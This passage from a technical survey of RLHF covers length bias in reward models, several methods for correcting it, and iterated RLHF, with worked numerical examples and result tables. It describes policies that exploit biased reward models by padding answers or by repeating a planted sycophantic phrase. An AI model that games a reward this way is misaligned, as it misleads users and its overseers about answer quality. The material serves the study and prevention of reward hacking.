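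For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging about 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct solution into a much wordier version averaging 477 words. A reward model that prioritizes correctness should score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the original or the wordier version.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Difference (points) |
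|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and it did well when the correct solution was verbose because it favoured longer solutions. All four newer models favoured shorter ones. The accuracy of AllenAI's model dropped from 81% to little better than chance when the correct solution was verbose.

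Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for verbosity. They did not compare versions of one model trained with and without that curation, so this is an inference. The rewriting model may also have introduced mistakes while adding words, in which case part of the drop would be justified.

Optimisation amplifies a bias against length in the same way. With the response lengths from the worked example and β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.002 points per token would cut the mean response length from 200 tokens to 128. In a maths solution, this could remove steps that the reader needs.

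The reversal does not hold on every set of prompts, even for one model. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correlated with length at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These figures pool different prompts, so they have the same weakness as those of Shen and colleagues. A better measure is the correlation between score and length within a single prompt, computed from 64 responses to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts. It averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. The two teams used different prompts and policies, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that length bias has fallen.

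A correlation of 0.10 can still matter after optimisation. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and everything else is as in the worked example, the formula gives a shift of 60 tokens, or 30% of the original mean. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the shift is 180 tokens.

### Padding in chat models

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measured excess length in the answers of finished policies. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Some are factual questions, such as which planet in the solar system is the largest, some ask for one line of code, and some are so unclear that the model should just ask what the user wants. The team wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many more characters a model used. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in these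 three categories.

They tested 76 models and settings available around the end of 2025. Excess length ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model near the top of the ranking, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.2 averaged 87, Claude Opus 4.5 97, Gemini 3 Pro 226 and DeepSeek V3.2 426. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between release date and excess length was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be due to chance.

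The excess length also varied within individual models, depending on the type of question and whether reasoning mode was on. Grok 4.1 Fast added a median of 4 characters to one-line coding answers and 263 to factual ones, while GPT-4o added 396 to coding answers and 49 to factual ones. Turning on reasoning mode cut DeepSeek V3.2's overall excess from 426 to 215 characters but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800. These counts exclude the reasoning itself.

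The prompts need only short answers, so nearly all of the extra text is padding by the benchmark's standard, although some users may welcome an added fact about Jupiter. The padding could come from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, a developer's preferred house style or a biased reward model. The scores are not enough to tell these causes apart, and the companies behind most of these models do not publish enough about their training to settle the question. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with RLHF, so its result shows that preference-based training need not make a model wordy.

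## Removing length bias from the reward model

Longer answers usually contain more content, so correcting for length bias requires either further evidence or an assumption about how much of the extra reward they receive is deserved. Developers can apply a correction to a finished reward model, to its training loss, or to the preference pairs used to train it.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

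The cheapest correction needs only a batch of scored responses. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is the score it ought to give plus a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y)

They estimate the bias at each length as the average score of responses of about that length, and subtract it.

Suppose a 400-token answer scores 2.0, and answers of that length average 1.5. A 200-token answer to the same prompt scores 1.6, and answers of that length average 0.9. Subtracting the average for each length gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.7, so the order reverses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the raw scores predict that 60% of people prefer the longer answer, and the corrected scores predict 45%.

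The calibration treats the whole 0.6-point gap between the average scores of 400-token and 200-token answers as length bias, but some of the gap may come from better content. If content accounts for c points, the bias is 0.6 − c, and subtracting it from the longer answer's 0.4-point lead leaves a true lead of c − 0.2. The reversal is therefore an error whenever content accounts for more than 0.2 points, a third of the gap. Suppose the prompts ask about the side effects of drugs, and longer answers score higher because they usually list more of the real ones. The calibration then ranks an answer that leaves out some side effects above a more complete one.

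Huang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the true difference in score between responses of any two lengths averages zero across the dataset. They also assume that the bias changes slowly with length and that the batch contains enough responses near every length.

The last two assumptions favor different averaging windows, because a narrow window may contain too few responses and a wide one mixes lengths whose biases differ. The team's preferred version replaces the plain average with locally weighted regression. At each length, it fits a straight line to a fixed fraction of the batch, giving the nearest responses the most weight. It then reduces the weight of responses whose scores are far from the fitted curve and repeats the fit.

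The team tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs, and used each model's scores on those pairs as the batch. Calibration raised the benchmark score by 3.11 points on average. Models with a strong length bias gained the most, and models with a weak one changed little. The team also relabelled preference pairs with calibrated scores and trained policies on them with DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Calibrating about 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The same procedure worked for other measurable features, such as Markdown formatting.

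The batch pools responses to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero point. Fein and colleagues warn that a correction fitted to pooled scores may not carry over to choices among answers to one prompt, as in best-of-N. The correction can even make the bias worse. Suppose easy questions get answers of 100 and 200 tokens, with scores of 2.0 and 2.5, while hard questions get answers of 200 and 300 tokens, with scores of 0 and 0.5. The longer answer leads by 0.5 on every question. But the pooled averages at 100, 200 and 300 tokens are 2.0, 1.25 and 0.5, so the calibration corrects for an apparent penalty on length by raising the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones. The longer answer then leads by 1.25 on every question. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve would solve the problem in this example, but it requires several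 responses to each prompt.

### Removing a direction from the model's internal state

The calibration compares long answers with short ones that may contain less information. Fein and colleagues make a fairer comparison by holding the content fixed, using the concise and verbose versions of correct maths solutions described earlier.

They record the reward model's last hidden state, the vector h from which the final layer computes the score, for every solution. The average vector for the verbose versions minus the average for the concise ones, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. The correction removes whatever part of a response's vector lies along that direction:

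h_new = h − (p · h) p

If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, this correction lowers the score by (w · p)(p · h). Suppose w · p is 0.3, and p · h is 4 for a verbose solution and 2 for a concise one. The correction then subtracts 1.2 points from the verbose solution's score and 0.6 from the concise one's. In a reward model that penalises verbosity, w · p is negative, so the correction raises the verbose solution's score more. Developers therefore don't need to know in advance whether the model favours or penalises verbosity.

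For the solutions used to find p, the correction makes the average scores of the verbose and concise versions exactly equal, because the difference between their average vectors lies entirely along p. The correction therefore has to be tested on other text. Fein and colleagues report that it significantly narrowed the gap between verbose and concise solutions, both in the older model that favoured length and in newer ones that penalised it, without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions. They also report no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

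The method assumes that a single direction captures most of the bias. Fein and colleagues found this a workable approximation for length, the position of an answer among several options, and uncertainty. Reward models penalize expressions of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with one. Developers can remove several directions at once after making them perpendicular to one another. The method did not work on sycophancy or on a preference for the style of particular language models. The team suggests that these biases are entangled with real signs of quality and with each other, so removing one direction may only redirect them.

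The pairs also determine what the correction removes as verbosity. If the longer solutions explain their steps more clearly, p partly represents explanation, and removing it lowers the reward for clear explanations. This matters little when the only goal is a correct answer to a school maths problem, but it would matter to a student who wants to understand the solution.

### Training the reward model to ignore length

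Developers willing to retrain the reward model can put the correction into its loss. Shen and colleagues did this in 2023 with a *product of experts*. Two models score each response, and training fits the sum of their scores to the labels. Adding Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the two models' odds, hence the name. One model is meant to learn the length bias, and only the other, the main model, is used to train the policy. In their plots, the main model's scores were more even across lengths than an ordinary reward model's. The method relies on the biased model learning only the preference for padding. If it also learns the value of completeness, the main model loses that too.

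In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced ODIN, a reward model with two output heads, one for length and one for quality. Training discourages correlation between the quality head's score and length, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality head. Zero correlation rules out a linear trend, but the score can still depend on length in other ways. For example, if responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though length determines the score.

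#### Equal score distributions at every length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from a stricter definition in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They consider a reward model free of length bias if changing only a response's length would not change its score. Checking this directly requires rewritten responses, which they consider very hard to obtain, so they enforce the weaker condition that scores be statistically independent of length. Any unbiased reward model in their causal framework meets this condition, but a biased one can too.

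Their method sorts responses into bins by length and adds a penalty to the usual preference loss:

loss = preference loss + λ · sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It uses the function whose average differs most between them, so it can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

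A second, "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, so longer responses can still score higher on average. Suppose preferred responses average 1 point and rejected ones −1 at every length. If people prefer 60% of the long responses and 40% of the short ones, long responses average 0.2 and short ones −0.2. The unconditional version would push these averages together. The conditional version keeps this difference, which comes from the labels, whether people preferred the long responses for their content or for their length.

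The clearest test of the method used an artificial bias towards agreement instead of length bias. The team added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional penalty to 20%.

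To test their method on length bias, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO at various settings. Both versions of their reward model generally gave better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When the reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, a larger λ moved shorter responses up the ranking. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reduced bias, but a reward model that has begun to penalise length would show the same pattern.

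The penalty can also damage what the reward model has learned. In a test where the policy classified film reviews as positive or negative, the conditional penalty cut accuracy from 74% to 56% on reviews that mentioned music, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%.

#### Fitting a curve to the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, keep ODIN's use of correlation but drop the straight line. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

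1. An ordinary reward model learns from the preference pairs and picks up a length bias.
2. A small second network, which sees only the length of each response, learns to predict the reward model's scores as closely as it can.
3. The two models then take turns, switching every eight steps. The reward model learns to fit the labels while reducing the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, and the small network keeps updating its curve.

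In the 0, 1, 0 example, the small network could learn the peak at 200 tokens, and its predictions would then correlate perfectly with the scores. If the network can learn any curve, the correlation reaches zero only when the average score is the same at every length. The calibration of Huang and colleagues has the same target, so FiMi-RM makes the same mistake when longer answers are better on average. But FiMi-RM reaches that target differently, because the reward model must still fit the labels and can learn to rely on other features.

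The fitted curve shows that the bias is not linear. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the score rose steeply and almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that suited the short answers would overcorrect the long ones.

Zhao and colleagues split the test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. People preferred the longer one in 58% of pairs.

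| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

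With Qwen, FiMi-RM corrected about 3.7 verdicts in every 100 test pairs and turned about 4.1 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy fell on pairs where labelers preferred the longer response because the model stopped relying on a shortcut, since always choosing the longer response would score 100% on those pairs. That is probably true of many of them. In others, the longer response may have been better, but we can't tell how many from the labels because the people who made them may share the bias.

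The policy results partly support their interpretation. With Qwen, choosing the best of eight responses using FiMi-RM gave a length-controlled win rate of 72.6% against the SFT model, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary reward model and 71.4% for ODIN. Average response length fell from 148 tokens to 125. With Gemma, the win rate rose from 62.9% to 66.7% and average length fell from 179 tokens to 123. After DPO on pairs relabelled by each reward model, FiMi-RM led by 3.6 points with Qwen and 2.1 with Gemma.

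Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether the correlation should be zero, noting that people often prefer thorough explanations with supporting evidence and that some users ask for long answers.

### Rewriting responses to separate content from length

Changing an answer's length while keeping its content fixed would show how much of its score is due to length. In the calibration example, the 400-token answer scored 2.0 and the other answer scored 1.6. Suppose someone rewrites the 400-token answer in 200 tokens without losing any content. If the rewrite scores 1.8, it still beats the other answer at equal length, so its content justified the higher score. If the rewrite scores 1.4, the original lead came from length.

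Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, run this test on a large scale and use the results as training data. From a public dataset of 699,000 preference pairs, they selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000 of them. GPT-4o-mini then produced two kinds of rewrite:

- Content-fixed rewrites keep the meaning and change the length to match the other response in the pair, for example by cutting repetition or adding filler.
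- Length-fixed rewrites keep the length and change the content, for example by removing a detail or substituting wrong information.

The team sorted lengths into five bins and treated responses in the same bin as equally long. A small classifier checked whether each rewrite kept or changed the meaning as intended. This left about 938,000 rewritten pairs, roughly 19 for every original pair.

A reference reward model then scored the originals and the content-fixed rewrites. If its preference between A and B reversed in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions, the team classified the pair as length-biased. This happened in 47% of pairs. For a biased pair in which the model had favoured the longer response A, they trained the new reward model to prefer B to A′, the version of A cut to B's length, and to prefer A to A″, a version of the same length with worse content. These comparisons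 train the model to rank A″ < A′ = A < B. The final dataset had 412,286 pairs.

Both responses in the first kind of comparison have the same length, so the reward model cannot use length as a cue. The second kind trains the model to use content.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs and tested it on human comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The original model chose the longer response about three times in four, and the fine-tuned model chose it about half the time. The training therefore removed a strong preference for length but did not teach the model to recognise when the shorter response was better. On the first version of RewardBench, average accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is close to chance, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

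The policies improved much more. Using the new reward model in PPO instead of the original raised the length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat from 19.0% to 37.2%. The ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, although the answers were little more than half as long. Shorter answers alone don't explain the gain, because the team's version of ODIN produced even shorter ones and won only 11.3% of comparisons, or 12.2% with length control. One possible explanation is that a reward model can be poor on benchmark pairs and still be useful on the responses that one policy writes, but these experiments don't establish this.

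The method depends on the quality of the rewrites. Some 400-token answers can't be cut to 200 tokens without losing content. If a rewrite drops a useful point and the reward model lowers its score, the reversal looks like length bias even though the lower score is correct. The classifier only labels whether the meaning was preserved, yes or no, so it may miss a small omission.

The new labels also come from the reference reward model, not people. When the model scores B above A′, the team treats that ranking as correct because the lengths match. Matching lengths removes one source of error, but the reference model's other biases carry over to the new model, as in the self-training described earlier. The length-fixed pairs avoid this problem because the team deliberately made one response worse.

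### Comparing instructions for the same response

Whether a long answer is good also depends on the request. A 300-word reply fails if the user asked for 50 words but may be exactly right if they asked for an essay. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that methods which make scores independent of length ignore this difference.

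They first tested how much reward models' choices depend on the prompt. They trained reward models on the OpenAssistant dataset, then replaced every test prompt with an empty or randomly chosen one. Accuracy hardly changed. For one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, it was 63.9% with the right prompts, 64.1% with empty prompts and 64.4% with random ones. The models made the same choice as before in more than 85% of pairs. Always picking the longer response would have been right in 59.8% of pairs. When prompts set explicit length limits, the models were no better than chance at picking the response that met the limit, despite their strong preference for length.

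The obvious remedy is to add length limits to the prompts and train on which of two responses is better under each limit. Reward models learned this quickly, but their judgement of content got worse. The team's method keeps the response fixed and compares prompts. For a preferred response, it adds a limit that the response breaks, and teaches the model that the response suits the original prompt better. For a rejected response, it adds a limit that the response meets, and teaches the model that the response suits the new prompt better. The probabilities have the usual Bradley–Terry form:

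P(original prompt fits better) = sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x with a broken limit, chosen))

P(limited prompt fits better) = sigmoid(r(x with a met limit, rejected) − r(x, rejected))

In the South African example, adding "in 20 words or fewer" to the question should lower the score of GPT-4's 33-word answer and raise the score of "Jacob Zuma". The reward model learns from these comparisons and the original pairs.

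Both kinds of comparison are necessary. When the team used only the first kind, the model learned to lower the score whenever the prompt contained a length limit, even if the response met it. Using only the second kind caused the opposite error. In both cases, accuracy fell close to that of an ordinary reward model.

To reduce length bias in the test itself, the team had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response shorter and once with it longer. Across six base models, ordinary reward models were right on 54% to 61% of these pairs and ODIN on 56% to 68%. The new method reached 70% to 73%. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 55.6% to 72.4%.

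The team also used 7-billion-parameter reward models to train a smaller Qwen2 policy with PPO. The policy's win rate against the model it started from was 40.3% with the ordinary reward model, 45.0% with ODIN and 49.3% with the new method, which also more than halved the length of the responses. Even with the new method, the policy did not win most comparisons. A DPO version of the method did better, raising the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 42.5% with standard DPO to 64.3% and making responses about a sixth shorter.

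The method reduces length bias, but it is less clear why. Each new comparison uses the same response twice, so any reward for length cancels out. If the score were simply the sum of quality, a length bonus and a term for following instructions, the new comparisons would train only the last term, and the original pairs would still reinforce the length bonus. Cai and colleagues suggest that training explicitly on length helps the model distinguish length from quality. This would require the network to change how it represents length, but the experiments measure accuracy and do not examine those representations.

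### Data, computing cost and the loss of deserved credit

The corrections differ widely in what they need and in when they penalise a good long answer.

| Correction | Additional data | Additional computing | When deserved credit is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A batch of scored responses, no labels | Seconds on one processor | Longer answers are better on average |
| Removing a direction | Concise and verbose versions of the same answers | Finding the direction, then a small adjustment to each score | The verbose versions also explain more |
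| Product of experts, ODIN, MMD penalty, FiMi-RM | None | Training the reward model with an extra loss or a second network | Longer answers are better on average |
| Rewritten pairs | About 19 rewrites per original pair | A language model to write them, a classifier to check them, and fine-tuning | The shorter rewrites leave something out |
| Comparing instructions | Length limits added to existing prompts | Training on up to three times as many comparisons | The model applies limits too broadly to prompts without one |

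Of these methods, only calibration works when developers can see a reward model's scores but not its parameters. Removing a direction requires access to the hidden states but leaves the parameters unchanged. The other methods need training, and training only a small set of added parameters may not be enough. When Kim and colleagues did this instead of updating the whole reward model, accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was shorter stayed at about 25%.

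Calibration, ODIN, the unconditional MMD penalty and FiMi-RM need the fewest resources but also use the least information about content. They estimate the effect of length from how it varies with the score, so they cannot distinguish padded answers from thorough ones. They are safest on data where longer answers are no better on average. A developer can check this on a few hundred pairs by having people judge the original answers and shortened versions that keep the content. If people still favour the originals of the longer answers, part of the length preference comes from their own bias, and training the reward model to match their labels would restore it.

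Rewritten pairs make it possible to distinguish padding from content in individual answers, if the rewrites are faithful. Comparing instructions allows the same response to receive a high score when the user wants detail and a low one when the user asked for a single sentence, whereas a curve fitted to length alone subtracts the same amount in both cases.

Distribution shift affects all of these corrections, as well as the reward model itself. Once training has lengthened the policy's responses, a calibration curve fitted to the SFT responses has very few scores to average at the new lengths. Developers can easily refit the curve on the policy's current responses because this requires no labels. A correction built into the loss depends on the old preference pairs, which contain few responses of the new length, so extending it to that length requires new pairs or rewrites of the policy's own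 answers.

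## Collecting new preferences as the policy changes

Human comparisons of the current policy's responses provide evidence about which of those responses are better, which reweighting and self-generated labels cannot provide. *Iterated RLHF* collects these comparisons in rounds. Each round produces a new reward model and a new policy, and that policy generates the responses for the next round. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely go through the RLHF steps only once. Many papers call the procedure "online RLHF", although Song and colleagues use that name for PPO with a fixed reward model.

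### One round, step by step

In each round, developers:

1. sample pairs of responses from the latest policy;
2. have people label which response in each pair is better;
3. combine the new pairs with those from earlier rounds, or discard the old ones;
4. fit a new reward model to the resulting dataset;
5. choose where the new policy starts and which reference policy the KL penalty uses;
6. train the policy against the new reward model;
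7. stop before the policy moves too far from the responses that the reward model learned from.

Preference labels only cover responses the policy writes, so developers often vary how they sample them. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes sampling the two responses in each pair from different versions of its chat model, with different amounts of randomness. In Anthropic's early iterated training, Bai, Jones and colleagues served several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

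*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) objects that ordinary sampling explores only passively, through the policy's own randomness. If the policy writes some excellent type of response once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 20,000 pairs will contain only about four examples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more active approach, which changes how the reward model is fitted:

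minimise: preference loss of r − α · J*(r)

Here J*(r) is the value that the best policy would achieve if r were the true reward, and α sets the weight of this term. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, the formula favours one under which a policy could achieve a high reward, so the next policy tries responses that the data have not ruled out. This deliberately overrates responses whose quality is uncertain, so it makes sense only if someone will label them in the next round.

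### Later rounds of the one-feature example

In the one-feature example, the true reward is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1, and the reward model is a straight line. Suppose that in every round developers fit the line to the latest policy's responses only, and also use that policy as the reference. If its mean is m, the line's slope is 2 − 2m, and training moves the mean to m + (s²/β)(2 − 2m), where s is the standard deviation of x, 0.2. The distance from the peak then changes by a constant factor:

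1 − new mean = (1 − m) · (1 − 2s²/β)

| β | Factor | Mean of x at the start and after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | True reward after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30, 0.86, 0.972, 0.994 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.30, 1.42, 0.75, 1.15 | 0.94 |
| 0.04 | −1 | 0.30, 1.70, 0.30, 1.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | −3 | 0.30, 3.10, −5.30, 19.90 | −356 |

At β = 0.1, each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the peak. At β = 0.02, each round triples that distance, even though the reward model is always the best possible line for the current responses. For example, when the mean is 3.1, the new line has a slope of −4.2, which correctly points back towards the peak. Training then moves the mean 8.4 units in that direction, far past the peak.

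New data therefore help only if the policy doesn't move too far between collections. In this example, the distance shrinks only if β exceeds s², which is 0.04. Early stopping also works. If developers keep β at 0.02 but stop each round after 2 nats, the mean can move by at most 0.4 per round. It goes from 0.3 to 0.7, then to 1.1 and back to 0.7, so the true reward stays between 0.87 and 0.95.

Keeping the old data makes the straight line worse. At β = 0.1, a line fitted to equal numbers of responses from the SFT model and the first policy has a slope of 0.84, compared with 0.28 for the new responses alone. The second round then overshoots to 1.20 instead of stopping at 0.97. A quadratic reward model benefits from the old data because it can fit both groups at once. Suppose it is first fitted to 1,000 SFT responses, with the same measurement noise as before. The typical error in its x² coefficient,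 whose true value is −1, is 0.56. Adding another 1,000 SFT responses would reduce the error to 0.40, while adding 1,000 responses from the first policy would reduce it to 0.18. Using only the first policy's responses would leave it at 0.56.

Old data can also help when the reward model is a straight line and the policy restarts from the SFT model in every round, with the SFT model as the fixed reference. With new data only, the line is fitted around 0.86 and is too flat for a policy that restarts from 0.3, so at β = 0.1 the mean goes from 0.86 to 0.41 and then 0.77. It eventually settles at 0.61, the same mean that training on the true reward with the same penalty would give. With pooled data, the mean goes to 0.64 in the second round and stays close to that. The true reward is then about 0.83, below the 0.96 that a moving reference allows, because the penalty keeps pulling the policy back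 towards the SFT model. At β = 0.02, pooling keeps the swings from growing, at least in the early rounds. The mean goes to 3.1, −2.5, 3.1 and 2.6, whereas with new data only it goes to 3.1, −8.1 and 36.7.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, relate the convergence question to *performative prediction*, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. A reward model is performatively stable if refitting it on the responses of a policy trained against it gives the same reward model. With a moving reference, the stable line in the example is the flat one at x = 1. The theory guarantees steady convergence to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the reward model produce only small changes in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this last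 condition. In the example, changing the slope by 0.1 moves the mean by 0.04 at β = 0.1 and by 0.2 at β = 0.02.

### Evidence that fresh comparisons help

Bai and colleagues adopted iterated training because their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of good responses in the data. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two responses at every turn. The comparisons for helpfulness came from three sources:

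- 44,000 from the initial model, which the team had trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of good dialogue.
- 52,000 from best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16.
- 22,000 from RLHF policies, which the team replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks.

In each round, the team added the new comparisons to the existing ones and trained new reward models and policies, rather than continuing to train the old ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained without the weekly data. The team named two confounds. The new policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could read longer conversations.

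The team ran a controlled comparison to remove both confounds. They trained one policy on the 44,000 initial comparisons and another on a dataset of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The team concluded that iterated training works. The result shows that a dataset with responses from better policies is more useful than an equally large one without them, but it does not isolate the effect of the weekly RLHF data, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling. The people labelling the data also changed during the project, and the team thought that their work had probably improved. The prompts used in reinforcement learning differed too, because each policy's prompts came partly from its own dataset.

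Meta used the same approach on a larger scale for *Llama 2*. It collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. Before each new version, annotators compared responses from the latest models, because the team had found that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new distribution of responses. The team also kept older open-source datasets in the training data and saw no harm from them. The final version beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The models improved steadily, but there was no parallel series trained without new comparisons.

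*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) measures how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. The paper describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected up to a given date, then tested it on batches from before and after that date. The table gives the accuracy on comparisons of responses in recorded conversations.

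| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model with 72% accuracy on the newest batch in its training data had only 56% to 62% accuracy on the next batch. Adding that batch to the training data restored the model's accuracy without reducing it on older batches. In live conversations between annotators and the characters, the September model scored 60.8% on the September batch and at most about 51% on any later batch.

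The team attributes the lack of conflict between batches to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. However, the batches differed in users' messages and the product's features as well as the policy, and some responses came from older models or from rewriting prompts. If any of the test pairs were also used in training, memorisation would explain part of the recovery.

Later comparisons also become harder to judge. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, trained on data from all three sources, was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the initial model, 70% from best-of-N sampling and 67% from RLHF policies. Their explanation is that good responses are harder to tell apart. As the Llama 2 models improved, annotators likewise rated a growing share of pairs as near-ties. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs in which annotators called one response significantly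 better, but on only 54.7% of near-ties.

### Iterating without new human labels

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure for researchers who cannot afford repeated human labelling. They trained a reward model on open-source preference data and used it in place of human annotators. In each of three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy generated several responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They paired the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

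| Policy | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterated DPO | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1 |

(Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.) The annotator never changed, so the extra rounds could not correct its preferences.

This limitation affected the length of responses. Within a single prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation with length of only 0.06, much lower than in the early reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied. The responses still became much longer than the SFT model's. Dong and colleagues then subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores used to choose the pairs. This shortened responses by about 42% and raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score fell to 22.1. Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard,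 which has no correction for length, may favour long answers.

### Which data, reward model and starting policy to keep

Wolf and colleagues compared the choices in steps 3 to 5 directly. They ran four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the pairs, then trained a proxy reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters on them. They started the proxy from the same checkpoint each round, so no errors carried over through its parameters. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

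The team varied three things:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest batch only; all batches; a sample from all batches with a constant total size |
| Reward model | The latest only; the average of all models' scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with the average of their parameters |
| Policy's starting point | The SFT model; the last policy; a point between the last policy and its own starting point |

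Training on all batches of preference data gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats from the SFT model. Every policy in this comparison started from the SFT model and used only the latest reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances with all three ways of choosing data.

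The first round and the version of the fourth round that used only the latest batch each had 1,000 comparisons, so more labels cannot explain the improvement between them. Comparisons between responses from a trained policy were more useful than comparisons between SFT responses. Keeping all batches probably worked better than sampling from them because the full dataset was larger, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round versus 1,000 in the sample. The team draws the same conclusion.

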